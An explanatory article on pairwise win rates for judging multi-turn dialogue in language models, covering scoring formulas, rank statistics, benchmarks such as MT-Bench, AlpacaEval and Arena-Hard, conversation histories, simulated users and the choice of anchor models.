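# Pairwise Win Rates for Judging Multi-Turn Dialogue in Language Models

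## What a win rate is and how it came to be used for dialogue

To compute a language model's pairwise win rate, an evaluator collects the model's replies to a set of test questions, pairs each with a second reply to the same question, and asks a judge which is better. The win rate is the share of these comparisons that the model wins, with each tie counting as half a win. Researchers rely on it where no answer key exists, as with advice, creative writing and conversation, because two good replies to the same message can differ in almost every word. The judges were mostly people until 2023, but now they are usually other language models, which are faster and much cheaper.

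### The parts of a comparison

In a pairwise comparison, a judge, who can be a person or a language model, reads the user's message and two replies, A and B, and chooses A, B or a tie. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), a study of whether source titles and citation marks sway a judge, uses this format. The study also records which reply came first, to measure the effect of order alone on the verdict.

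One of the two replies comes from the model under test. The other is usually a reference response, which stays the same for every model tested. Evaluators use a reference to limit the number of comparisons. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that the number of possible pairs grows quadratically with the number of models. Ten models make 45 pairs, and 50 models make 1,225. With one set of reference responses, 50 models need only 50 sets of comparisons.

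The word "reference" can confuse anyone who reads several of these papers. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), it means a high-quality answer that the judge sees alongside the two candidates as an aid to marking, and that answer does not compete with them. AlpacaEval, a well-known win-rate benchmark, compares every reply with a fixed one, but its developers still count it among "reference-free" methods because they use "reference" to mean an answer key.

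A round is one user message and the model's reply (many papers call this a turn), and the dialogue history is all the rounds before the reply being judged. In one of Zheng and colleagues' test conversations, the user asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then tells the model to rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. A judge who saw only the second round could check the letters but not whether the post was a rewrite or entirely new, so the judge's prompt must also include the first round.

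*Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey since extended to April 2026, includes the current user message in the history, so its histories are one message longer. It also separates static tests, in which the evaluator fixes the conversation, or at least the questions, in advance, from interactive tests, in which the model's reply changes what the user writes next.

A judge could instead score each reply separately, and the evaluator could then compare the scores, but the scores tend to bunch together. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's GPT-5 scored replies separately from 0 to 100, two replies to the same prompt got identical scores 67% of the time. Among four candidates, the highest-scoring reply tied with at least one other in 99% of cases. When the same judge saw both replies together, on 7,000 pairs, it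 almost always chose one, even though the prompt allowed a tie, and its choices recovered information that the separate scores had hidden. However, a judge that never declares a tie between two equally good replies must be choosing on something other than quality. The paper warns that comparison can amplify a judge's biases, depending on the task and the prompt.

*PAIREVAL* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2024) provides a fairly clean test of direct rating against comparison for dialogue. The same small model, Llama-2-7B-chat, was trained on the same conversations, once to rate a reply directly and once to choose the better of two. Comparison brought the spacing of the scores closer to human ratings, raising the average Pearson correlation across six sets of ratings from 0.50 to 0.59. It barely improved their order, with the rank correlation rising only from 0.62 to 0.63. The set-up was unusual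 because the replies being compared came from different conversations.

### Reading the number

The usual formula gives half credit for a tie:

$$\text{win rate} = \frac{\text{wins} + \tfrac{1}{2} \times \text{ties}}{\text{number of comparisons}}$$

A model that wins 5 of ten comparisons, ties 2 and loses 3 has a win rate of (5 + 1) / 10, or 60%, if a tie counts as half a win. *PublicAgent* (2025), which evaluates a system of language-model agents for analysing public data, uses the same rule, scoring a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Other papers leave ties out, as Zheng and colleagues do in one of their charts, and the same ten comparisons then give 5 / 8, or 62.5%. Counting only outright wins and dividing by all ten gives 50%. It helps to check how each paper counts ties before comparing their win rates.

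A win rate of 50% means parity with the reference responses. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) set out two properties that follow from this and that any adjusted win rate should keep. A model compared with itself must score 50%, and if the tested model and the reference are swapped, the new score must be 100% minus the old one. Evaluators can easily use both properties to check their own code. If the reference responses score 56% when compared with themselves, something other than quality is affecting the verdicts.

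The score is therefore relative to the opponent, and a low one does not necessarily mean the replies are poor. In Dubois and colleagues' 2024 results, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 won only 15.8% of its comparisons against the newer GPT-4 Turbo. Alpaca-7B, a much weaker model, won 2.6% against the same opponent. If Alpaca-7B had supplied the reference responses instead, the same GPT-4 replies would presumably have won nearly every comparison.

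A win rate measures how often a model's replies beat the reference, but it doesn't measure by how much. A model whose replies are slightly better ten times out of ten scores 100%, while one that wins six times by a wide margin and fails badly four times scores 60%. If a tie counts as half a win, ten ties score 50%, the same as five wins and five losses, though a user would notice that the second model is less consistent. Some evaluators ask the judge for a graded verdict, such as "much better" or "slightly better", to recover part of this information.

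Two biases in judges come up throughout the literature. Position bias is the tendency to favour a reply because of where it appears in the prompt. Length bias, which Zheng and colleagues call verbosity bias, is the tendency to favour the longer reply even when it is no better.

### Agreement, rank order and strength

Researchers often check verdicts with Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two raters agree beyond chance; 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Suppose two judges rule on the same ten pairs without ties, each picks the tested model five times, and they agree on eight pairs. Chance alone would make them agree on half, so kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. If each judge instead picks the tested model nine times and they still agree on eight pairs, chance alone would produce agreement on 82% of pairs (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and kappa is about −0.11. The raw agreement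 is 80% in both cases, but in the second it is no evidence that the judges see the same qualities in the replies. Such lopsided results are common when a strong model meets a weak reference, so an agreement percentage alone can mislead.

Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree, for example a benchmark's ranking of a group of models and human voters' ranking of the same models. It is the number of pairs of models that the two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in different orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. If two rankings of four models differ only by a swap of two neighbours, five of the six pairs are in the same order and one is not, so tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67.

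The Bradley–Terry model gives each competitor a strength and predicts from the strengths who wins each pair. It is older than its name: according to *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024), Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. If competitors i and j have strengths $\pi_i$ and $\pi_j$, then

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}$$

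A competitor of strength 3 should beat one of strength 1 in 75% of comparisons. If the reference has strength 1, a model with a 60% win rate has strength 1.5, because 1.5 / 2.5 is 0.6. Estimating strengths becomes useful when some pairs of models have not been compared. Suppose model A beats B in 75% of comparisons and B beats C in two thirds of them. Strengths of 6, 2 and 1 fit those results and predict that A will beat C about 86% of the time, even without a direct comparison. The prediction assumes that one number is enough to describe each model, and it will fail if C is good at exactly the things that A does badly.

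Chatbot Arena, a public website where people vote between models, ranks them by a rescaled Bradley–Terry strength. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) calls it naive to average each model's win rates instead. With averaging, a model that mostly faced weak opponents would rank too high. The Bradley–Terry method requires that pairings be chosen without bias and that a chain of comparisons link every model to every other.

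### From word overlap to model judges

The results in this history date from 2016 to 2024 and concern models that are now obsolete. What survives from them is the method.

Early researchers on open-ended dialogue borrowed their measures from machine translation. The best known, BLEU, counts the short word sequences that a reply shares with one recorded human reply. This works tolerably for translation, where acceptable answers resemble each other. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) showed why it fails for conversation. In the paper's example, one speaker suggests going to see a film. The recorded human reply declines and proposes something active, while the model's reply accepts and mentions a film about Turing. The model's reply is reasonable but scores 0 because the two replies share no words.

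Liu and colleagues then compared such metrics with human ratings of individual replies. On chat from Twitter, the best rank correlation was about 0.36. On technical help conversations about the Ubuntu operating system, they could not distinguish any metric's correlation from zero. The human ratings were consistent. When the researchers split the raters into two groups, the groups' scores correlated at about 0.95. BLEU scores were also clearly lower for Twitter replies whose length differed from the recorded reply's by more than about six words, while human ratings barely changed.

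Researchers next tried training a metric on human scores. *Towards an Automatic Turing Test* (2017) found that word overlap tracked human judgement on 4,104 replies even less well than earlier work had suggested, and that its own trained metric, ADEM, tracked it far better. Human trials still remained the standard in dialogue research. *ACUTE-EVAL* (Li, Weston and Roller, 2019) had people choose between two whole conversations, and a model matched against itself came out close to 50–50, as it should.

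Pairwise voting reached the public in the spring of 2023, when LMSYS launched the Chatbot Arena website (*Chatbot Arena*, 2023). A visitor chats with two anonymous models side by side, votes for the better one, and only then sees their names. The site collected about 4,700 valid votes in roughly its first week and around 30,000 in a month. Its operators first ranked the models with Elo ratings, which are also used in chess, and later switched to Bradley–Terry. By the time of *Chatbot Arena* (2024), they were preparing to release 100,000 votes. But collecting thousands of votes takes too long for a developer who wants to test a new version of a model every few days.

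Zheng and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the Arena, proposed using a strong language model in place of the voters. Their MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories, including writing, roleplay, mathematics and coding. GPT-4's verdicts matched human verdicts about as often as human verdicts matched one another, and model judges soon became routine.

AlpacaEval, from the same year, turned the idea into a leaderboard of win rates. It uses 805 instructions that its developers chose to represent what users typed into the web demo of Alpaca, an early instruction-following model. Tatsu Lab's *AlpacaEval Leaderboard* describes a first version with reference responses from Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. By 2024, GPT-4 Turbo both wrote the reference responses and judged the replies. In that version, the judge gives a probability that the tested model's reply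 is better, and the win rate is the average of those probabilities, so a probability of 0.7 counts as 0.7 of a win. Later versions also report a length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for differences in reply length. Tatsu Lab's *alpaca eval*, the software's documentation, notes that the instructions may not represent advanced use and that automatic judges may favor style over factual accuracy.

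New papers still use AlpacaEval. *SP^2DPO* (2026), a paper on training models from preference pairs, reports both raw and length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates. But according to *What is AlpacaEval?*, a glossary entry by the software vendor Klu, the leaderboard was last updated in December 2024 and contains no models from 2025 or 2026.

Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built Arena-Hard because they were dissatisfied with easy questions. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, they sorted 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena into 4,000 topics. A language model then scored each prompt on seven qualities, such as specificity and the need for domain knowledge, and the researchers drew 500 prompts from the topics that scored well. The judge compares each reply with one from an early version of GPT-4 on a five-step scale. It does this once in each order, which makes 1,000 verdicts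 per model and costs about $20. A Bradley–Terry model then turns the verdicts into scores.

Arena-Hard was validated by comparing its ranking of 20 leading models with the human ranking from Chatbot Arena. Kendall's tau was 0.80, compared with 0.78 for length-controlled AlpacaEval and 0.64 for MT-Bench. Twenty models form 190 pairs, so Arena-Hard ordered about 19 pairs the opposite way from the voters, and MT-Bench about 34. SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena*, a third-party summary, lists a second version with 500 new hard prompts and 250 creative writing prompts.

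These benchmarks made the win rate a standard score for chat assistants, but they test very little conversation. AlpacaEval uses single instructions. Arena-Hard draws its prompts from a pool that deliberately excludes multi-turn exchanges. MT-Bench stops after the second round, so a model never has to handle more history than one earlier message and its own reply.

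## Deciding what the judge compares

An evaluator who wants to test longer conversations must first decide what the judge will compare. In a single-reply comparison, both models receive the same dialogue history and the same new message, and the judge picks the better reply. In a per-round choice, a person chats with two models at once and picks one of their replies in every round. In a whole-conversation comparison, each model holds its own conversation and the judge reads both transcripts.

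Single-reply comparisons are easy to run because every model can use the same stored histories, and both replies answer the same message. But they measure how well a model continues a conversation that it may not have taken part in. If a model tends to ask about the user's weekend in every round, a judge who sees only one of its replies won't notice the repetition. Comparing whole conversations exposes the habit, but the results are noisier because the two conversations can differ in topic and in how the user behaves.

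### Reading two whole conversations

Li and colleagues designed ACUTE-EVAL with this kind of repetition in mind. Paid crowdworkers served as judges and read two complete conversations side by side, each between a different model and a human partner. The models' messages appeared in colour and the partners' in grey, because the judges had to ignore how well the partners talked. The judges then picked one of the two models and could not call a tie.

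The researchers chose the wording of the question by experiment. They wrote 13 questions about how engaging, interesting, human or knowledgeable a speaker was. For each question, about 20 workers compared a conversation between two people with one between a person and a weak, repetitive model. The researchers kept the wordings that produced the most agreement. For engagingness, that was "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?", with 87.5% agreement. Wording sometimes made a large difference. Only 70% of workers agreed on which speaker was more boring, compared with 87% for the best question about interest. However, with about 20 answers per question, one vote moves the figure by roughly five points, and each task used a single hand-picked pair of conversations, so the experiment could identify bad questions but could hardly rank the good ones.

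Chats with people take time to collect, so Li and colleagues also tried self-chat, in which a model plays both speakers and people only judge the transcripts. Self-chat needed fewer hours of paid work to reach a statistically significant result. Among the nine pairs of models with engagingness ratings in earlier papers, self-chats showed a significant difference for all nine, the older ratings for five, and chats with people for three.

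A statistically significant difference in self-chats may not carry over to chats with people. Hugging Face's model ranked in the middle of seven when it talked to people, but its conversations with itself quickly degenerated, and it ranked last on those. Another model, Lost in Conversation, beat it in 54% of comparisons based on chats with people and 81% of those based on self-chats. The other models kept the same order in both. Self-chat is therefore a reasonable early check during development, but a model that does badly in it may still do fine with people.

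### Judging each round or the whole conversation

Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, compared ACUTE-EVAL with other methods on six-round chats. In the per-round comparison, workers saw one reply from each model after every message, and the reply they picked became part of the conversation. In the whole-conversation comparison, workers read pairs of transcripts, either of chats with people or of self-chats. Workers also chatted with a single model, marking each reply as they went and rating the model from 1 to 5 at the end.

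Every comparison involved BlenderBot3B, a chat model with 2.7 billion parameters that the researchers expected to win. One opponent was the same model without its minimum reply length of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). Another had 90 million parameters, and the third had no final training on dialogue. The table gives BlenderBot3B's win rates when workers judged which model they preferred. For the single-model methods, the researchers drew ratings at random for each model and counted how often BlenderBot3B's were higher.

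| How the opponent differed | Per-round choice | Whole chats with people | Whole self-chats | One model, each reply marked | One model, rated at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter replies | 74% | 77% | 82% | 55% | 58% |
| Smaller model | 49% | 56% | 55% | 59% | 60% |
| No dialogue training | 93% | 70% | 66% | 64% | 71% |

Per-round choice was best at distinguishing the model without dialogue training, whose replies often made little sense in context. Smith and colleagues suggest that such replies are obvious to someone in the middle of the conversation but easier to miss when reading the transcript later. The gap between methods was even wider when they asked which model seemed more human, with 93% for per-round choice and 54% for transcripts of chats with people. Whole-conversation comparisons were best at detecting the difference in reply length, and final ratings did slightly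 better than the other methods when the models differed in size.

The 93% comes from the per-round column, for which the researchers dropped the first round and gave each conversation to the model that won more of the remaining rounds. This pushes lopsided results towards 100%. If every round counts equally, the figure is 82% against the model without dialogue training and 67% against the one with shorter replies. The ranking of methods also assumes that BlenderBot3B is the better model, so that a higher win rate means a more sensitive method. That assumption is doubtful when the models differ in reply length. Side-by-side reading makes a difference in length easy to see, so a method that detects it well may just be more exposed to length bias.

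Per-round choice shows when in a conversation a difference appears. Against the smaller model, BlenderBot3B won only 26% of first rounds, perhaps because it opened with "Hi" or "Hello" much less often. It then won between 38% and 62% of the later rounds. In a two-round test, the first round would have made up half the result. Final ratings, by contrast, followed the marks for later replies more closely than those for earlier ones, which suggests that workers mostly remembered the end.

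For each pair of models and each question, a per-round comparison took an average of 5.7 hours of paid work and a whole-conversation comparison took 6.0, so cost did not determine which to use.

In *Towards Credible Human Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialog Systems Using Interactive Setup* (2023), Liu, Lange and colleagues compared making workers pick a winner in each round with letting them approve both replies, one or neither. They estimated that reliably detecting a ten-point difference in win rate would take 196 rounds with the forced choice and 667 with free approval. But the forced choice can exaggerate the difference between two equally good or equally bad replies, because the worker has to pick one. The researchers also had experts re-judge 60 of the free-approval conversations. The experts agreed only moderately (0.44 to 0.51) with the people who had held those conversations, so a reader's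 verdict is not a close substitute for a participant's.

A less obvious weakness of per-round choice is that it rarely tests how well a model continues after its own mistakes. The chat continues from the preferred reply each round, so its history mixes both models' replies and leaves out many of the worst ones.

### Who writes the history

In the survey *Beyond Single-Turn*, Li and colleagues put the difference between static and interactive tests into formulas. For a static test, the evaluator prepares $N$ histories in advance and pairs each one with a target:

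$$(h_1, y_1),\ (h_2, y_2),\ \ldots,\ (h_N, y_N)$$

Each $h_t$ is the history up to and including the current user message, and each $y_t$ is the target against which the evaluator checks the model's reply. In an interactive test, the next user message $q_{t+1}$ depends on the reply $r_t$ that the model has just given:

$$q_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid h_t, r_t)$$

When a model asks a good clarifying question in a live conversation, the user supplies the missing detail. The same question doesn't help the model in a static test, because the user's next message is already written.

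MT-Bench falls between the two definitions. The survey counts it as static because its second question never changes, but the history before that question contains the tested model's own first reply. A fixed second question works as long as it suits any first reply, as "rewrite your post" does, but "I'll take the second hotel" makes no sense if the model named only one.

The earlier replies in a history can come from a recorded human conversation, another model, or the model under test. Dialogue conditioning places the first rounds of a stored conversation before each test question, so every model gets the same history. This makes the comparison clean, but it also removes any mistakes the tested model would have made in those rounds.

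In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026), nine models wrote air traffic control messages, with a history that was either the true transcript or included their own earlier messages. In one exchange, a model working from its own history answered "Roger" three times in a row and failed to end radar service and hand the aircraft over to another facility when it had to. Given the true transcript, the same model gave the instruction correctly, so a test that used only that transcript would have recorded a success. Including the models' own messages had a large effect under an overloaded prompt, where the messages drifted away from the real ones within ten turns, but no effect under three lighter prompts.

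The two measurements can give very different results. Suppose a model makes a mistake in 10% of rounds and never recovers from one. With a fixed, correct history, its sixth reply is good 90% of the time. With its own history, the sixth reply is good only if the model has made no mistakes in all six rounds, which happens about 53% of the time (0.9⁶). Real models sometimes recover, so the true gap should be smaller.

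In *KnowMT-Bench* (2025), a test of long factual answers, models answered the same final question more accurately after a correct supplied history than after one they had written themselves. They were also more accurate with the supplied history than with no history, so a longer context was not harmful in itself. The quality of a model's earlier replies had a correlation of 0.36 with the accuracy of its last one.

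Who wrote the earlier replies in a conversation can change which side wins a pairwise comparison. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, took 350 real conversations of five to ten rounds and had four models answer each message from the second round on. Each model answered once with the full history and once with every earlier reply replaced by a placeholder, and GPT-5 judged which answer was better. The full history had the advantage on quality when the earlier replies were the stored ones, written by other chatbots. When each model's own replies were used instead, the preference reversed for two of the four, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. The margins may have been small, since the paper elsewhere describes the results for those two models as rough ties. A plausible explanation is that a small model gains from reading a stronger model's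 replies but loses from rereading its own.

### What happens when earlier replies are replaced

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) introduced a set-up that splits a complete instruction into pieces and reveals them over several rounds. Models did worse than when they received everything at once. They often attempted a full answer too early and then relied on that wrong attempt. This suggested that a model's own replies cause some of the decline, but the paper did not separate their effect from the effect of receiving the information in pieces.

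Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tried to separate the two. They ran 627 instructions from six kinds of task through five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. Splitting the instructions lowered every model's average score by 0.137 to 0.224 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then replayed the finished conversations, keeping the user's messages but replacing every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged", and had the same model write the final reply again.

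Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577 (95% confidence interval for the gain: 0.013 to 0.041). The average effect is real but small, and it combines large effects in both directions. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that required the model to call software functions and fell by 0.133 on programming. On tasks that a model either passes or fails, the replacement turned 51% of the failures into passes and 15% of the passes into failures. The gain did not come from a shorter history. On a subset of 264 conversations, repeating "Acknowledged" to match the length of the original reply raised scores by 0.068, compared with 0.069 when it was used once.

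Li and colleagues tested which replies mattered by replacing one at a time and letting the model rewrite everything after it. They did this for 237 conversations in which splitting the instruction had hurt the result. In 64% of them, at least one replacement improved the final score. On average, replacing the reply raised the score at 32% of the positions in a conversation, left it unchanged at 58% and lowered it at 11%. The reply's distance from the end of the conversation made almost no difference.

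Since these conversations had already gone wrong, some would have turned out better on any second attempt. The researchers controlled for this in 40 conversations from one model, Qwen3-14B, by regenerating the later replies with and without the replacement. The replacement still added 0.085 on average. This is good evidence that a model's own words affect what it does next, although the check covers only one fairly small model. The results were also somewhat unstable. When the researchers reran 60 of the strongest replacements twice, with settings meant to remove randomness, only 43 had the same kind of effect all three times.

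These are task scores, such as whether a program passes its tests, and they do not measure how much a win rate would change. The replay also keeps the user's original messages, whereas a real user might have reacted to "Acknowledged" by repeating the request. Still, the findings are a reason not to assume that a score earned on a supplied history will hold when the model writes its own.

Carried-over mistakes also turn up in ordinary chats. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, a user asks for code that uses UMAP, a method for plotting complex data, and later asks for t-SNE instead. The model copies a setting from its UMAP code into the new code, which causes a bug. Without the earlier reply in its history, it writes the t-SNE code correctly. An automatic check found such carry-over in 104 of 729 GPT-5.2 replies (about 14%).

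### What the judge is shown

Even if the model writes its own history, the judge may not see that history. Suppose a model tells a user in the second round that a museum is closed on Mondays, and in the sixth round the user proposes going on Monday. Reply A plans the visit, and reply B points out that the museum will be closed. A judge who sees only the sixth round has no reason to mark A down and may prefer it as more helpful. *MultiChallenge* (2025) includes tests in which the user's last message contradicts something the model said earlier.

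A judge that doesn't see the earlier rounds also cannot tell when the model has forgotten something from them. If the user mentions a nut allergy in the first round and asks for a dessert in the eighth, a judge without the first message cannot penalise an almond cake. A win rate from such a judge measures the quality of the last reply on its own, so the label "multi-turn" describes only what the model read.

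Huang and colleagues used three versions of the judge's prompt, which cover most of the practical options. The first gives the judge a single shared history, which is enough when both replies follow the same stored conversation. The second shows a separate history for each side, for cases where each model has written its own earlier replies. The researchers added the third, which shows only the user's messages, because long earlier replies might distract the judge as well as the model.

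The judge with the full history modestly preferred answers written with the earlier replies to answers written without them. Under the third version, the two often did about equally well. Huang and colleagues take this as support for their view that models often do not need their earlier replies. But a judge that cannot read those replies also cannot detect when an answer contradicts them, which would produce the same shift. Deciding between the two explanations would require checking the disputed verdicts by hand for contradictions.

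When the two models have separate histories, comparing only their latest replies can mislead the judge. Suppose one model misunderstood the task in the second round and has continued smoothly since, while the other understood it but has just given a slightly clumsy reply. A judge asked only which latest reply is better may reward the first model for being consistent with its own mistake. An evaluator who wants a verdict on the whole conversation should ask the judge to compare whole conversations, as ACUTE-EVAL does.

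### Simulated users

Interactive tests need someone to write the user's turns. People are slow and expensive, so evaluators often use another language model instead. The evidence on how well this works is mixed.

*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) reports the more favourable results. The researchers collected 909 conversations in which people worked with nine models on mathematics problems or documents and then rated them. They also had a simulated user hold similar conversations, which a language model rated. With a plain prompt, the rank correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.61 for mathematics and 0.55 for documents. It rose to 0.77 and 0.70 when the simulator also received a profile of the person it was imitating, with details such as typical message length. However, the researchers extracted each profile from that person's actual conversation, so an evaluator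 without such conversations cannot count on the same improvement.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. GPT-5.2, as the service agent, succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users. The simulators made the work easier because they tended to give all the relevant details at once and rarely complained. When GPT-4o simulated the user, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. Simulated users also rated the quality of the conversation too generously.

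The choice of simulator matters too. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) changed only the model that played the customer, and the service agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. They also compared simulated customers with real ones in the United States on 18 tasks, grouped by difficulty. Success rates with simulated customers differed from those with real customers by an average of 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

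None of these studies measured pairwise win rates, which might be less affected. If an easy-going simulated user helps both models equally, the comparison between them is still valid. But some models handle vague requests and impatient customers better than others, and a simulator that is always clear and polite will hide that difference. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then repeating a smaller set of tasks with people to see whether the models rank in the same order.

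## Choosing the reference responses

A win rate measures how often the judge prefers the tested model's replies to the reference responses, so its meaning depends on which references the evaluator chooses. The choice also affects how many comparisons are needed to detect a difference. The reference is usually an answer that comes with the dataset, a reply from an anchor (a fixed model used as a baseline), a reply written by a person, or the tested model's own reply under another condition.

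### What each kind of reference measures

Using the answers that come with a dataset avoids having to write new ones. Persona tests, for example, can use those in RoleBench, a role-playing dataset. The win rate then shows whether a model does better than the person or model that wrote the answers, so it helps to know who wrote them. Each answer fits only the conversation history it came with, so it is of little use once the model being tested writes its own earlier replies.

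An anchor is a model whose replies serve as the reference responses for every model tested. Anchors are suited to ranking a group of models. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) shows that anchors differ widely across several benchmarks its software can run. AlpacaEval and the first version of Arena-Hard both use versions of GPT-4, but the second version of Arena-Hard uses OpenAI's o3-mini for its hard prompts and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing. Scores from the two versions of Arena-Hard are therefore not comparable.

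Comparing a model's replies with human-written ones can show whether it does as well as a person. But a benchmark with human references may not use them as the opponent. In *HREF* (2024), a test of instruction following, each item has an instruction, a reply from an anchor model and a human reply. The score estimates how often people would find the tested model's reply at least as good as the anchor's, using the human reply as a guide. The anchor is Llama 3.1 405B Instruct, according to *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes how its developers built the test. In two of the task categories, the score is based on how similar each reply is to the human one, but it is still a win rate against Llama.

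The reference can be the tested model's own reply under another condition, so that the win rate measures the effect of changing the condition. A later section uses a model's single-turn replies as the reference to test whether its replies get worse in longer conversations. The two replies are usually close in quality, which keeps the win rate near 50%, but it doesn't measure how good either reply is.

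Chance matters more in such a comparison, because models pick their words partly at random and even two runs of the same model will differ. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, had six versions of Llama answer 500 questions ten times each. In one condition each model drew its own random numbers, and in the other all the models shared them, which in practice means using the same random seed. With separate draws, Llama 8B and a compressed copy of it ranked joint first. With shared draws, the two tied 24% more often in direct comparisons, and only the original ranked first.

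The paper also gives an invented example in which the ranking of three models changes. There are two questions, each with one good and one bad answer. Model 1 gives the good answer 40% of the time on the first question and always on the second. The figures are 48% and 90% for model 2, and 50% and 89% for model 3. If only outright wins count, model 3 comes first with separate draws and model 1 comes first with shared ones. If a tie counts as half a win, each model's score depends only on how often it gives the good answer overall (70%, 69% and 69.5%), so model 1 comes first either way. Half credit doesn't remove the extra noise, though, so an evaluator who compares a model with itself should share the seed or collect several replies per question.

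### Why the strongest model makes a poor anchor

Evaluators often pick a leading model as the anchor because it seems a natural gold standard. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tested this choice on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0. Five language models judged replies from all 231 pairs of 22 models on every prompt. Each judge gave 173,250 verdicts, for a total of 866,250.

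For each judge, the researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to all the verdicts to get an all-pairs ranking. They then ranked the models again using only the comparisons with one anchor, once for each of the 22 possible anchors. They compared each single-anchor ranking with the all-pairs ranking and with Chatbot Arena's human ranking from September 2025.

With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best anchor by the all-pairs measure was Gemma 3 27B, with a Kendall's tau of 0.96, and the worst was OpenAI's o3, with 0.82. The Gemma ranking reversed 5 of the 231 pairs, and the o3 ranking reversed 21. Yet o3 was the strongest model in the group, while Llama 4 Maverick, the second-worst anchor with 0.83, was one of the weakest. Agreement was highest for anchors ranked near the middle and lowest for those at the two ends.

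The table shows Kendall's tau for all five judges. "Best anchor" is whichever of the 22 did best on that measure.

| Judge | All-pairs ranking: best anchor | All-pairs ranking: o3 as anchor | Human ranking: best anchor | Human ranking: o3 as anchor | Human ranking: all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
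| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.33 |

The worst anchor was o3, for every judge and on both measures. The best and worst anchors differ by 0.16 to 0.30 in agreement with the human ranking. (The paper's text puts the gap at 0.19 for DeepSeek-V3, but the results for individual anchors give 0.26.) Switching from the worst judge to the best improves the all-pairs ranking's agreement with people by 0.18, so the anchor matters about as much as the judge, though evaluators usually give it much less thought.

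The evidence for avoiding the strongest model as an anchor is good, but it doesn't support fine distinctions among the others. The anchor that agreed best with the human ranking was the best of 22 tried, so some of its lead over the all-pairs ranking is presumably luck. Which anchors look good also depends on the measure. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, Qwen3 235B was the second-best anchor by agreement with the human ranking and the third-worst by agreement with the all-pairs ranking. Since even the all-pairs rankings agree only moderately with people, a well-chosen anchor can't make up for a judge whose preferences differ from theirs.

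A smaller test on AlpacaEval, with 11 models, showed that a weak anchor can make the ranking much worse. Using Mixtral 8x22B as the anchor reversed the order of 1 of the 55 model pairs relative to the all-pairs ranking, while using Falcon 40B, a much weaker model, reversed 11.

In an earlier study, *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried each of 18 models as the reference and found that, with most strong judges, a stronger reference gave worse agreement with the human ranking. They also found that using a single reasonable reference was almost as accurate as comparing every pair of models. With GPT-4 Turbo judging replies to the Arena-Hard prompts, the rank correlation with the human ranking was 0.93 when an early GPT-4 was the only reference and 0.94 when every pair was compared.

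Whether an anchor is mediocre depends on the models being ranked. Arena-Hard's anchor for hard prompts, o3-mini, was one of the best anchors for these 22 models. In a group of much stronger models, it would rank at the bottom, and the evaluator would need to pick another.

### Informative comparisons and sample size

With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so about two thirds of the comparisons did not help distinguish the other models from one another.

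Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative for two models if the judge's verdicts on them, each against the anchor, differ. If models A and B both lose to the anchor, the prompt says nothing about which of them is better. If A loses and B wins, it counts in B's favour. An anchor's informativeness is the share of such cases over all prompts and all pairs of models:

$$I = \frac{1}{N \binom{M}{2}} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{a<b} \mathbf{1}\left[v_{i,a} \neq v_{i,b}\right]$$

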